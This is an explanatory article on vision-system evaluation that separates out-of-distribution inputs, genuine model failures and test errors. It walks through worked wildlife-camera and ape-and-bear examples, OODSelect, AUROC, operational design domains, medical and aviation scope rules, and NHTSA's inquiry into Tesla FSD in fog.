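# Distinguishing out-of-distribution inputs from genuine model failure when evaluating a vision system

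## Three explanations for a wrong answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. To build one, developers collect pictures, have people label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. They then test it on a separate collection of labelled pictures, called the test set. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures for which its label matches the human one.

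An accuracy score doesn't show why a vision system got an image wrong. The image may be of a kind the system wasn't built to handle, the system may have learned the wrong thing, or the test itself may be at fault, for instance because someone mislabeled the image. An evaluator has to find out which of these happened before acting on a bad score, because the fixes have almost nothing in common.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical classifier, trained to tell apes from bears, that is enough to distinguish the possible explanations. The classifier is tested on pictures unlike those it was trained on, including apes of unfamiliar breeds, a meerkat and a house number. With the addition of a badly blurred photograph of an ape and a bear that an annotator mislabelled "ape", the set covers most of what can go wrong.

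### Why a house number comes out as an ape

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic governed by millions of adjustable numbers. The last step produces one raw score, a logit, for each label on the list. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With *a* for the ape logit and *b* for the bear logit:

probability of ape = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

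The classifier returns whichever label has the higher probability. The probabilities of "ape" and "bear" always add up to one, so it can't assign any probability to "neither". These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of 4 and 1 give "ape" a 95% probability, and so do logits of −6 and −9, even though both are low.

The classifier therefore has to label the house number as an ape or a bear. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, showed the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks labeled a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. Bendale and Boult considered two obvious fixes. Developers can add an "other" label, but they cannot collect training examples of every object that might turn up. They can also reject answers with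 a low probability, which helps somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown objects get low probabilities for every label.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a network trained on cats and dogs can label an airplane "cat" with high confidence. Training favours features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of those features even though it looks nothing like a cat.

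### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

The training distribution is the population of images and labels from which the developers drew the training data. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from that population, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Populations can differ in several ways, three of which come up often when evaluating vision systems.

Covariate shift is a change in how images look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. P(x), the mix of images, changes, but P(y|x), the label that belongs to a given image, does not. The blurred ape and the ape of an unfamiliar breed are both examples, because each is still an ape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists everyday causes such as a camera that starts to produce blurred images, unexpectedly heavy fog, and a car designed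 for American roads and imported to Britain.

Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a category the model has no label for, as with the meerkat and the house number, so no available answer is correct. Researchers often call the meerkat "near" OOD, since it is at least an animal, and the house number "far" OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on detecting OOD inputs uses "OOD" to mean semantic shift, but some also includes covariate shift. Two papers that report results on "OOD data" may therefore be measuring different things.

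*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) defines prevalence shift as a difference between training and test data in how common each label is, P(y), for tasks in which the label causes the image, as a disease causes its visible signs. What each class looks like, P(x|y), stays the same, so no single image need look odd, and the change is visible only in the set as a whole. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of apes and 70% of bears correctly. Its accuracy is 82.5% with equal numbers of each, but about 72% with ten bears to every ape, even though neither the classifier nor the look of the animals has changed. The mistakes on bears are genuine model failures in both tests, and the second test has more of them because it has a larger share of bears.

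The effect can be large. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks. They compared accuracy on a balanced test set with accuracy on sets in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. The two accuracies differed by up to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without recalibration, and by up to 0.41 when the researchers recalibrated the networks by adjusting their output probabilities.

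These definitions are less clear-cut than they sound. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) progressively brightened the test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. A network's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, then 0.552, then 0.379. It is unclear whether the pictures at 0.804 are out of distribution, because they look different from the training data but the network still gets four in five right. Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds an OOD test set has to decide subjectively where to draw the line.

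They also point out that the line, wherever it is drawn, does not separate right answers from wrong ones, because networks label some OOD pictures correctly and some ID pictures incorrectly. When explaining a bad score, then, "out of distribution" describes where a picture came from, and whether to blame the model for the wrong answer is a separate question.

### What the system is for

That depends on scope, the inputs and conditions the system is meant to handle, as its developer or user states them. Who gets to decide the scope can be contentious. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, gives a precise example: all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as perceived by passenger cars in 2016. Using the same recognition system on roads in the United States would be out of scope. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call the equivalent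 idea the operational design domain. Guérin and colleagues use "scope" differently, to mean the set of inputs a model gets right, regardless of what anyone intended it to handle.

Scope and training distribution overlap a good deal, but neither contains the other. Suppose the operator of the ape and bear classifier wants it to label photographs of any live ape or bear that zoo visitors take on their phones. And suppose a traffic-sign system has to cover all signs now valid in Germany, while its training pictures date from 2016. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or deprecated more than 40 signs in 2017 alone. That gives an example for every combination:

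| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | A sharp photograph of a bear of a familiar breed; a German sign in use since before 2016 | The blurred ape; the ape of an unfamiliar breed; a German sign introduced in 2017 |
| **Out of scope** | A cartoon bear, if the training pictures included cartoons; a German sign withdrawn in 2017 | The meerkat; the house number; an American sign |

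People argue about the top right cell. A model failure is a wrong answer to a correctly labelled input that is in scope, whether or not the input is familiar. If the classifier labels the blurred ape "bear", that is a model failure. The lack of blurred apes in the training data explains the error, but the operator asked for a system that could handle phone photographs. The new German sign is an example of semantic shift, so the system has no label for it and cannot be right. This is still a model failure, because the system is meant to read current signs. If the operator had asked for a system to handle only sharp photographs of the breeds in the training data, both ape pictures would move to the bottom row without any change to the classifier.

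MonuMAI, a phone app that classifies monuments as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque, shows how mixed a deployed system's inputs can be. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) report in *SeNeDiF-OOD* that users have uploaded thousands of pictures over more than four years. Some show no monument or a monument in another style, some are blurred, rotated or cropped, and some are deliberate attempts to fool the app. The researchers treat all of these as OOD, but add that a degraded image may still be in scope by its subject, even if the training data hardly covers that sort of damage. A blurred Gothic cathedral and a photograph with no building are both unfamiliar to the app, but it should be expected to classify only the cathedral correctly.

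Models also fail on in-distribution inputs. Hodge and colleagues separate gaps that come from the data from gaps that come from learning. In their traffic-sign example, a rare sign appears in only a handful of training images and the model never learns it. They count such a sign as OOD for the model, but by the definition above it is in distribution, just scarce. A different sign may have plenty of training images and still go unlearned, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and those settings didn't work for that sign. More images should help with the rare sign but may do little for the other one.

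### When the test is wrong

A wrong answer can also come from a test error, which is a fault in the test's labels, images, preprocessing or scoring that makes a result misleading. For example, a classifier correctly returns "bear" for a sharp photograph of a familiar kind of bear, but the scoring script marks the answer wrong because the test set labels the animal as an ape. Another test error occurs when a script swaps the red and blue channels of every picture before the classifier receives it. This error is harder to recognise because the resulting mistakes look like a weakness of the model.

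Wrong labels are common in ImageNet, one of the field's main benchmarks. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked its 50,000 validation images against a later relabelling by people and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all missed, 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, so an image that every classifier misses is not necessarily a hard one.

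### The remedies, and the price of mixing them up

If the input is out of scope, the system should reject it and perhaps ask for another picture. If the model failed, the developers can collect more data of the kind it gets wrong or change how they train it. When neither is practical, the operator can narrow the stated scope and tell users about the change. If the test was wrong, somebody has to fix it and score the model again.

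Each remedy does little good, or does harm, when the diagnosis is wrong. If the developers mistake the house number for a model failure and retrain on thousands of extra pictures of apes and bears, the classifier will still label it "ape" or "bear", because those are the only labels it has. If they dismiss the blurred ape as an OOD input and install a filter that rejects unusual pictures, zoo visitors who take blurry photos will get no answer, even in cases where the classifier would have been right. Guérin and colleagues describe this as a loss of availability, and note that such a filter can also let through wrong answers on pictures that look ordinary. If the developers take the mislabelled bear for a model failure, they may prefer whichever version of the classifier repeats the annotator's mistake.

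The right fix also depends on the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) considers a hospital whose classifier starts to behave differently. If the disease has become more common, a simple recalibration of the outputs is often enough. If a new scanner has changed how the images look, the same recalibration can make the output probabilities much less trustworthy. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike help with a scanner change but fail when the disease rate has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes tools that output a single "unusualness" number, because an engineer cannot tell from that number alone whether to discard a picture, clean it up or retrain on it.

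### AUROC

Numbers of that sort come from an OOD detector, a rule that gives each input a score and flags it as out-of-distribution when the score passes a threshold. The number of mistakes depends on the threshold, so researchers usually report a figure that does without one. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots correct flags against false alarms as the threshold moves.)

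Suppose a detector scores three OOD pictures, giving the house number 0.9, the meerkat 0.7 and the blurred ape 0.4. It gives three ID pictures, all sharp photographs of familiar animals, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each OOD picture with each ID picture makes nine pairs, and the OOD picture scores higher in all but one, the blurred ape against the photograph at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) Because the AUROC compares pairs, it does not depend on how many pictures each group contains, so unlike accuracy it is unaffected by prevalence shift. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, measured how well a standard detector could pick out dogs, and got an AUROC of 0.537, which is near chance.

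An AUROC depends on which two groups are being compared. Suppose the classifier gets the blurred ape right and mislabels the sharp photograph that scored 0.2. Research on failure detection would compare wrong answers with right ones, so that photograph joins the house number and the meerkat among the wrong answers. The six scores are unchanged, but now only six of the nine pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

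## Why one accuracy figure fits several explanations

Suppose a classifier names the animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, choosing from a list of ten. Its developers hold back a validation set, which is labelled photographs from the same population as the training data, and the classifier gets 90% of them right. A park then tries it on 1,000 new photographs and it gets 810 right, or 81%. At least three different causes can produce that 81%.

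The park may have animals that aren't on the list. If 100 of the 1,000 photographs show such animals, the model gets all of them wrong. If it is still 90% accurate on the other 900, it gets 810 right, which makes its overall accuracy 81%.

The model may also be bad at night photographs. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs were taken at night, and the model gets 45% of those and still 90% of the 800 daytime ones right, its total is again 90 + 720 = 810, or 81%. Evaluators call a subset of images that share an attribute, such as being taken at night, a slice.

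Wrong labels could also explain the score. If the park's staff mislabelled 100 photographs and the model never matches a wrong label, the scoring script marks all 100 as mistakes. If the model gets 90% of the other 900 right, the score is again 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if it also names the real animal in 90 of the mislabelled photographs, its true accuracy is still 90%.

The assumption that the model never matches a wrong label is strong. With only two animals on the list, a model that gets the animal wrong in a mislabelled photograph must match the wrong label, so the score becomes 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model whose training labels contained the same mistakes might match wrong labels even more often.

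The park can tell these causes apart, but only by measuring something else:

| Cause | What to measure | What the park would find |
|---|---|---|
| Animals not on the list | Have someone who knows the local wildlife check whether each animal is on the list | 90% accuracy on the listed animals, and 100 photographs with no right answer available |
| Poor performance at night | Use the cameras' time stamps to score day and night separately | 90% by day, 45% by night |
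| Wrong labels | Have people relabel a random sample without seeing the old label or the model's answer | About one label in ten is wrong, and accuracy returns to about 90% after correction |

Relabeling only the 190 photographs counted as mistakes is quicker, but it misses every photograph where the model and the staff made the same mistake. The corrected score can therefore go up but never down.

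The park also needs all three measurements on the same photographs, because the causes can overlap. For example, people also find dark photographs hard to label. If half the night labels were wrong, a model that is really 90% accurate at night would score 45% (0.5 × 0.9), so a low night score doesn't prove that the model is bad at night.

### More unknowns than observations

All these sums have the same form. Split a test into *k* groups that don't overlap, and write *w* for each group's share of the images and *a* for the model's accuracy on it. The overall accuracy *A* is then

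A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

The shares add up to one, so only *k* − 1 of them can vary freely. Adding the *k* accuracies gives 2*k* − 1 unknowns, but the test score provides only one equation. With four groups (ordinary photographs, unlisted animals, night photographs and wrong labels), there are seven unknowns.

Assumptions can fill in a few of them. Suppose accuracy is still 90% on ordinary photographs and zero on unlisted animals and wrong labels. With *u*, *m* and *n* for the shares of unlisted animals, mislabelled photographs and night photographs, and *a* for the accuracy at night, a score of 81% means that

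0.9u + 0.9m + (0.9 − a)n = 0.09

That is still one equation with four unknowns. A test with 4% unlisted animals, 2% wrong labels and 8% night photographs answered with 45% accuracy satisfies it as well as any of the three pure cases. Gains and losses can also cancel out, so something may have changed even if the score stays at 90%. Formal methods for dividing a drop among causes face the same shortage of equations, so they need extra measurements or assumptions.

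Testing more models also leaves more unknowns than scores, since each model adds one score and *k* new unknown accuracies. Still, researchers noticed a pattern across large collections of models, and many found it reassuring for some years.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on both ID and OOD images. They then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. Models usually lost accuracy on the OOD images, but those that did better on ID images also did better on OOD images.

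The line is straight only on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2, so differences near 0% and 100% are stretched out. A straight line then accounted for 99.6% of the variation across 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built using the original method, and 98.4% across 162 satellite-image models tested on images from later years.

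One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model has to spot tumours and the OOD images come from a different hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, up to 95%.

Many people took the rising line as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) explain in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* why such links should produce a falling line. If two kinds of object each have a typical background, and the backgrounds are swapped in the OOD images, then the more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the ID images and the worse it does on the OOD ones.

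Teney and colleagues also found real datasets where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose: Camelyon17 and four of five others. Other researchers had missed this pattern partly because of the models they chose. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten passes through the data, and within most of the networks, longer training went with higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared.

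### OODSelect

The choice of images can also hide a falling line, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Suppose model B has a higher ID accuracy than model A. On 30% of the OOD images, A scores 50% and B scores 40%, but on the other 70%, A scores 60% and B scores 80%. The mixture equation gives overall OOD accuracies of 57% for A and 68% for B, which hide the fact that B is worse on 30% of the images.

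Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets directly. It works like this:

1. Train a large number of varied models on the ID training images, and measure each one's accuracy on ID images that it hasn't seen.
2. Run every model on every OOD image and record the results in a grid, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Fix a subset size *S*. Look for the *S* images that give the lowest possible correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset (both on the probit scale).

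The correlation here is the Pearson correlation, which runs from 1 for a perfect rising line to −1 for a perfect falling one. Trying every subset is out of the question, so OODSelect gives each image *j* a weight *sⱼ* between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or no. It then adjusts the weights little by little to reduce

correlation + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ sets how strict it is. The search can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best, and a subset with a falling line may not exist.

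Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, starting point and training settings. For Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife-camera images, they trained 2,980 models on photographs from three locations and tested them on 6,122 from a fourth. They also trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth.

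They compared each subset with a random one of the same size, and with the same number of images that the models most often got wrong. These are some of the correlations they report:

| Dataset | Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified | All OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 (14%) | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 | 0.85 |
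| Chest X-rays | 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The X-ray line still slopes downward with 55,000 images, 77% of the total, but is flat with 60,000. The paper gives two different correlations for the 55,000-image line, −0.60 in the main results and −0.46 in the appendix.

In Terra Incognita, the photographs that OODSelect left out tended to look like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The ones it picked included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots. But when Salaudeen and colleagues simply chose the images farthest from the training data, as measured by a separate image model, the correlation often stayed positive.

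OODSelect would miss a weakness at night if all the park's candidate models scored 45% then, because there would be no trend across models to detect. Slice discovery methods suit that case better because they look for groups of images that a single model gets wrong. Averaging can also hide opposite effects in other figures, such as the AUROC of an OOD detector.

### Could the reversal be an artefact?

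There are so many ways to choose 1,000 photographs out of 6,122 that a program searching them for a negative correlation might well find one in pure noise. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence about the models used in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to choose the images, 20% to tune the search and 20% to compute the final correlations. If an image had been chosen because of lucky or unlucky guesses by particular models, there would be no reason to expect the same trend from new models. They also tried keeping each family of architectures on one side of the split. The downward trend on the X-rays was then weaker but still there. The poor result on PACS is reassuring because it shows that the search can't produce a large reversal from every dataset.

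The OODSelect evaluation used separate models but did not split the images. OODSelect returns a list of particular files, with no rule for deciding whether a new photograph from the same camera belongs with them. The results on separate models are good evidence that the trend is a stable property of those images, but not that it would appear in images collected next month.

A few extreme models can also change a Pearson correlation greatly. The Spearman correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the models. For the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, it is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, so the order of the models barely reverses, though with 1,500 photographs it is −0.54. For the 10,000 X-rays, it is −0.99, the same as the Pearson correlation, which makes the X-rays the more convincing case.

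A correlation near −1 shows how consistently accuracy falls but not how far, so even a drop from 61% to 60% could produce one. The correlation can also come from a core of images with a strongly reversed trend, even if many others in the group show no trend. MIT EECS's press article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", but a negative correlation doesn't establish that. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the rising line "can be" an artifact of lumping different images together, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's "is often".

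### What causes the falling line

The paper's title names spurious correlations as the cause. The design rules out some other causes. The models had a label for every animal in the Terra Incognita test, so unseen categories can't explain that result. Prevalence shift can't explain much of the X-ray result either, since 39% of the selected X-rays were labeled "no finding", compared with 38% of the full set.

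Wrong labels are harder to exclude. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that OODSelect doesn't just select difficult or mislabelled images, because the most misclassified images usually give a correlation near zero. But a mislabelled image isn't always one that every model misses. In a task with two possible answers, a model that correctly classifies 80% of the mislabelled images scores 20% on them, and one that correctly classifies 90% scores 10%. Better models therefore score lower on these images even without a spurious correlation.

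Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, tested 12 classifiers on images of handwritten 3s and 5s after deliberately flipping 20% of the test labels. They then used a statistical model to estimate, for each image, whether stronger classifiers did better or worse on it. The images on which stronger classifiers did worse were mostly the mislabelled ones. When no labels were flipped, there were no such images.

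People who repair tests use this pattern to find faulty questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine language-model tests for questions whose results ran against those of the other questions. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each test, and in the worst test 84% of them had a real flaw. But Truong and colleagues note that sound questions can produce the same pattern if they require different skills.

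One result is weak evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text, without training them on these datasets. The correlation for these models on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Wrong labels should penalise any accurate model, so if they had caused the falling line, these models should have shown it too. The researchers warn against reading much into this because the models' training data may have included the images.

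Errors in the training labels are another possible explanation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was spuriously linked to the label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in distribution also tended to be more accurate out of distribution, despite the spurious link. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks memorise the whole training set, the trend reversed. The networks were at fault in that case, but a developer who looked only for a misleading feature would have missed the contribution of the label errors.

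For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues partly describe the affected patients. "Pleural Other", a category of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs, covers 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. That difference is too small to explain most of the selection, and it doesn't show which feature misled the models. Radiologists could relabel a sample of the selected X-rays and a sample of the rest to see whether wrong labels are more common among the selected ones. Showing that a particular feature misled the models would require changing that feature in the images and checking whether the models' answers change.

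## Deciding which inputs the model was meant to handle

No statistic can determine which inputs a model was meant to handle, because the same numbers are compatible with different intended uses. Suppose two parks run the same wildlife classifier on the same photographs, one to count animals around the clock and the other to count them only by day. Accuracy at night, distance from the training data and OOD detector scores are identical for the two parks, because they depend only on the model and the photographs. Yet a wrong answer at night is a model failure in the first park and out of scope in the second.

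Somebody has to make the choice, but statistics can still inform it by showing how many of the park's photographs come from night cameras or how far the model is from being useful on them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they compared 40 OOD detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They defined "out of distribution" separately for each dataset, because a universal boundary would presuppose a perfect detector. Evaluators have to declare scope in the same way, and should do so before the test. Industries that need a regulator's approval already have ways of documenting that scope.

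### Scope in official documents

For road vehicles, the industry standard SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The ODD can restrict the system to certain weather, places, times of day and types of road. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume a safety guarantee holds outside the ODD, and that the ODD of a car that drives itself everywhere is the whole real world.

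EASA (2024), the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes in its machine-learning guidance between the operational domain of a whole system and the more detailed ODD of the machine-learning part inside it. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the operational domain might be daylight landings on paved runways, and the ODD might add ranges for distance, brightness and blur. Developers define the ODD first, then use it to choose and prepare the training data.

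EASA also expects different behaviour on each side of the two boundaries. Inside the ODD, the model should perform as well as its developers promised. If an input is outside the ODD but still inside the operational domain, another function has to take over the job. Outside the operational domain, the job can't be done at all, so alerts and procedures have to keep the aircraft safe. EASA concedes that checking these limits is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. Developers also have little guidance on how to write the limits down, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a table format for both domains.

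Medical regulators look at a device's intended use. European Union law (Regulation 2017/745) calls this the "intended purpose" and bases it on the maker's label, instructions, clinical evaluation and promotional material, so an advertisement can widen a device's scope. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, photographed with a Topcon NW400 camera. The software gives a result only when the photographs are good enough.

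The scope also includes the rule for rejecting unusable images, and a strict rule can leave many patients without a result. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a Google system for the same disease that rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in Thai clinics. A little blur or a dark area was enough for the system to reject an image, even when it could have made a strong prediction. An accuracy figure for the remaining 79% leaves out the patients whose images were rejected.

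### Turning a scope statement into a test plan

A scope statement is usually too vague to test directly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to the carmaker Tesla, contains questions that would improve most test plans. The agency asks which kinds of poor visibility reduce the system's ability to see the road, and which of them the system detects. For those it detects, NHTSA asks when the system carries on and when it hands control to the driver, and how many seconds each step takes. It also asks for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with measurements such as the density of the fog, because "works in fog" is too vague without them.

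Suppose the park with round-the-clock cameras writes: "The system names the animal in any photograph from our fixed cameras, by day or night, if it is one of the ten on the list." Its test plan might look like this:

| Condition | Status | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Listed animal in daylight | In scope | Answer |
| Listed animal at night, in infrared | In scope | Answer |
| Listed animal seen through a fogged lens | Undecided | Answer or abstain; score it both ways |
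| Animal not on the list | Out of scope | Abstain |
| Photograph from a visitor's phone | Out of scope | Abstain |
| Lens covered in mud | Out of scope | Hand over: alert a ranger to clean the camera |

A system that abstains returns no label for one photograph, whereas handing over means passing the job to a person, who needs to know about it in time to act.

People should sort the photographs into these rows before they see the model's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide that a photograph was too foggy because the model got it wrong. Suppose they sort 1,000 photographs and find 850 in scope, 50 undecided and 100 out of scope. The model answers all of the first two groups and gets 765 of the 850 and 20 of the 50 right. Its accuracy is 90% if fogged lenses are out of scope and 87% (785 out of 900) if they are in scope. The park should report both figures until it decides which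 applies.

The out-of-scope photographs need a separate score. If the model abstains or hands over correctly on 60 of 100 and names an animal on the other 40, those 40 are failures of the system around the model, which was supposed to catch them. They are not model failures under the definition used here, since no answer was wanted. Abstentions on in-scope photographs also need a separate count, because a model that abstains on every hard one can look very accurate.

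### Should a model handle every change that keeps the label?

The fogged lens is a covariate shift, and people disagree about what a model should do with those. Researchers who work on robustness generally expect it to answer. They test classifiers on noisy, blurred or compressed copies of ImageNet pictures, and on drawings and cartoons of the same objects, and count every wrong label against the model. They reason that the correct label hasn't changed, and that a model that fails on these pictures has probably learned something narrower than what the object looks like. Allowing it to reject them would hide that weakness and leave users without an answer in ordinary bad weather.

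A label can still be correct when the image no longer contains the evidence for it. If mud covers the lens, the animal in front of the camera is still a bobcat, but the photograph no longer shows one. P(y|x) can stay the same while being spread over many labels. If 40% of the animals that pass the camera are deer and the mud hides everything, no model can do better than answering "deer" every time and being right 40% of the time. Better training can't help, so a model is right to abstain.

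Anthony and colleagues go further in favour of rejecting inputs. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts, then treated photographs with ink or charts as OOD inputs that a detector should flag. The ink doesn't change the diagnosis, but they argue for flagging because such marks make the networks less accurate and the image's medical records wouldn't show that the marks are present.

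But a mark beside a lesion doesn't hide it. The colour charts in the study covered less than 10% of each image, and a dermatologist could presumably ignore most of them. About a quarter of the study's skin photographs contained ink or charts, so a clinic with a similar mix would lose many patients' results by rejecting them all. If a clinic routinely marks lesions with ink, it makes more sense to call the errors model failures and retrain. Rejecting marked photographs can still be a sensible precaution until the model is retrained, if the detector works, which in the study often depended on the colour of the ink.

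Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that a detector should keep an image when the model's answer matches what a person would expect and reject it otherwise, whether the image is blurred, drawn, of an unknown category or ordinary. In practice they use each dataset's human labels as the expectation, so "in-distribution" roughly means that the model classified the image correctly.

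Changing which images count as in-distribution can reverse a comparison between detectors. Zhu and colleagues used an ImageNet network to compare GradNorm with a simpler detector that flags images whose highest softmax probability is low. They measured how many OOD images each detector let through at a threshold that kept 95% of the in-distribution images. The simpler detector was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when every ImageNet test image counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

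This is a reasonable standard for a filter meant to stop wrong answers, but it can't help explain a bad score. It makes every mistake out-of-distribution by definition, even one on a sharp photograph of a familiar bear. An evaluator who used it to set the scope could therefore never find a model failure. The same picture would also be in distribution for one model and out of distribution for another. And human labels can be wrong, as Guo found in ImageNet.

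Evaluators can also ask whether someone can name the object from the picture alone, without seeing any model's answer. This test would separate the muddy lens from the slightly foggy one. However, a radiologist can read an X-ray that a nurse can't, experts disagree with one another, and a model may be able to use faint details that people miss. The test also doesn't show whether the model was meant to handle the picture. Anyone can recognise a cartoon bear, but the park doesn't want cartoons counted. Human recognition is therefore best used to judge whether the evidence is in the picture, after the operator has decided which kinds of picture matter.

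### Tesla's driving system in fog and glare

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras no longer had a clear view. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency moved the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to a more serious stage. That stage is required before any recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026).

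Tesla's statements differ on whether its driving system is meant to handle fog. In the owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* offers the system for "most roadways" and "a variety of driving scenarios". Another page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance", but it doesn't tell drivers to switch the system off. Posts by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made broader claims. NHTSA's July letter lists Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which replied to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla posted that the system could drive in a whiteout. The agency asks Tesla whether each claim matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests.

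If FSD was meant to handle fog, its cameras and software failed at their main task, since in the crashes that NHTSA describes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If FSD wasn't meant to handle fog, it should have handed control to the driver in time, but NHTSA found that it gave no warning, or gave one only just before the crash. NHTSA alleges a defect in how FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver, so the agency can pursue it without first deciding whether FSD should drive in fog.

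Tesla can answer that the driver is part of the system. Its manual requires drivers to stay fully attentive and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without an alert. NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not have known camera performance had degraded, and it asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

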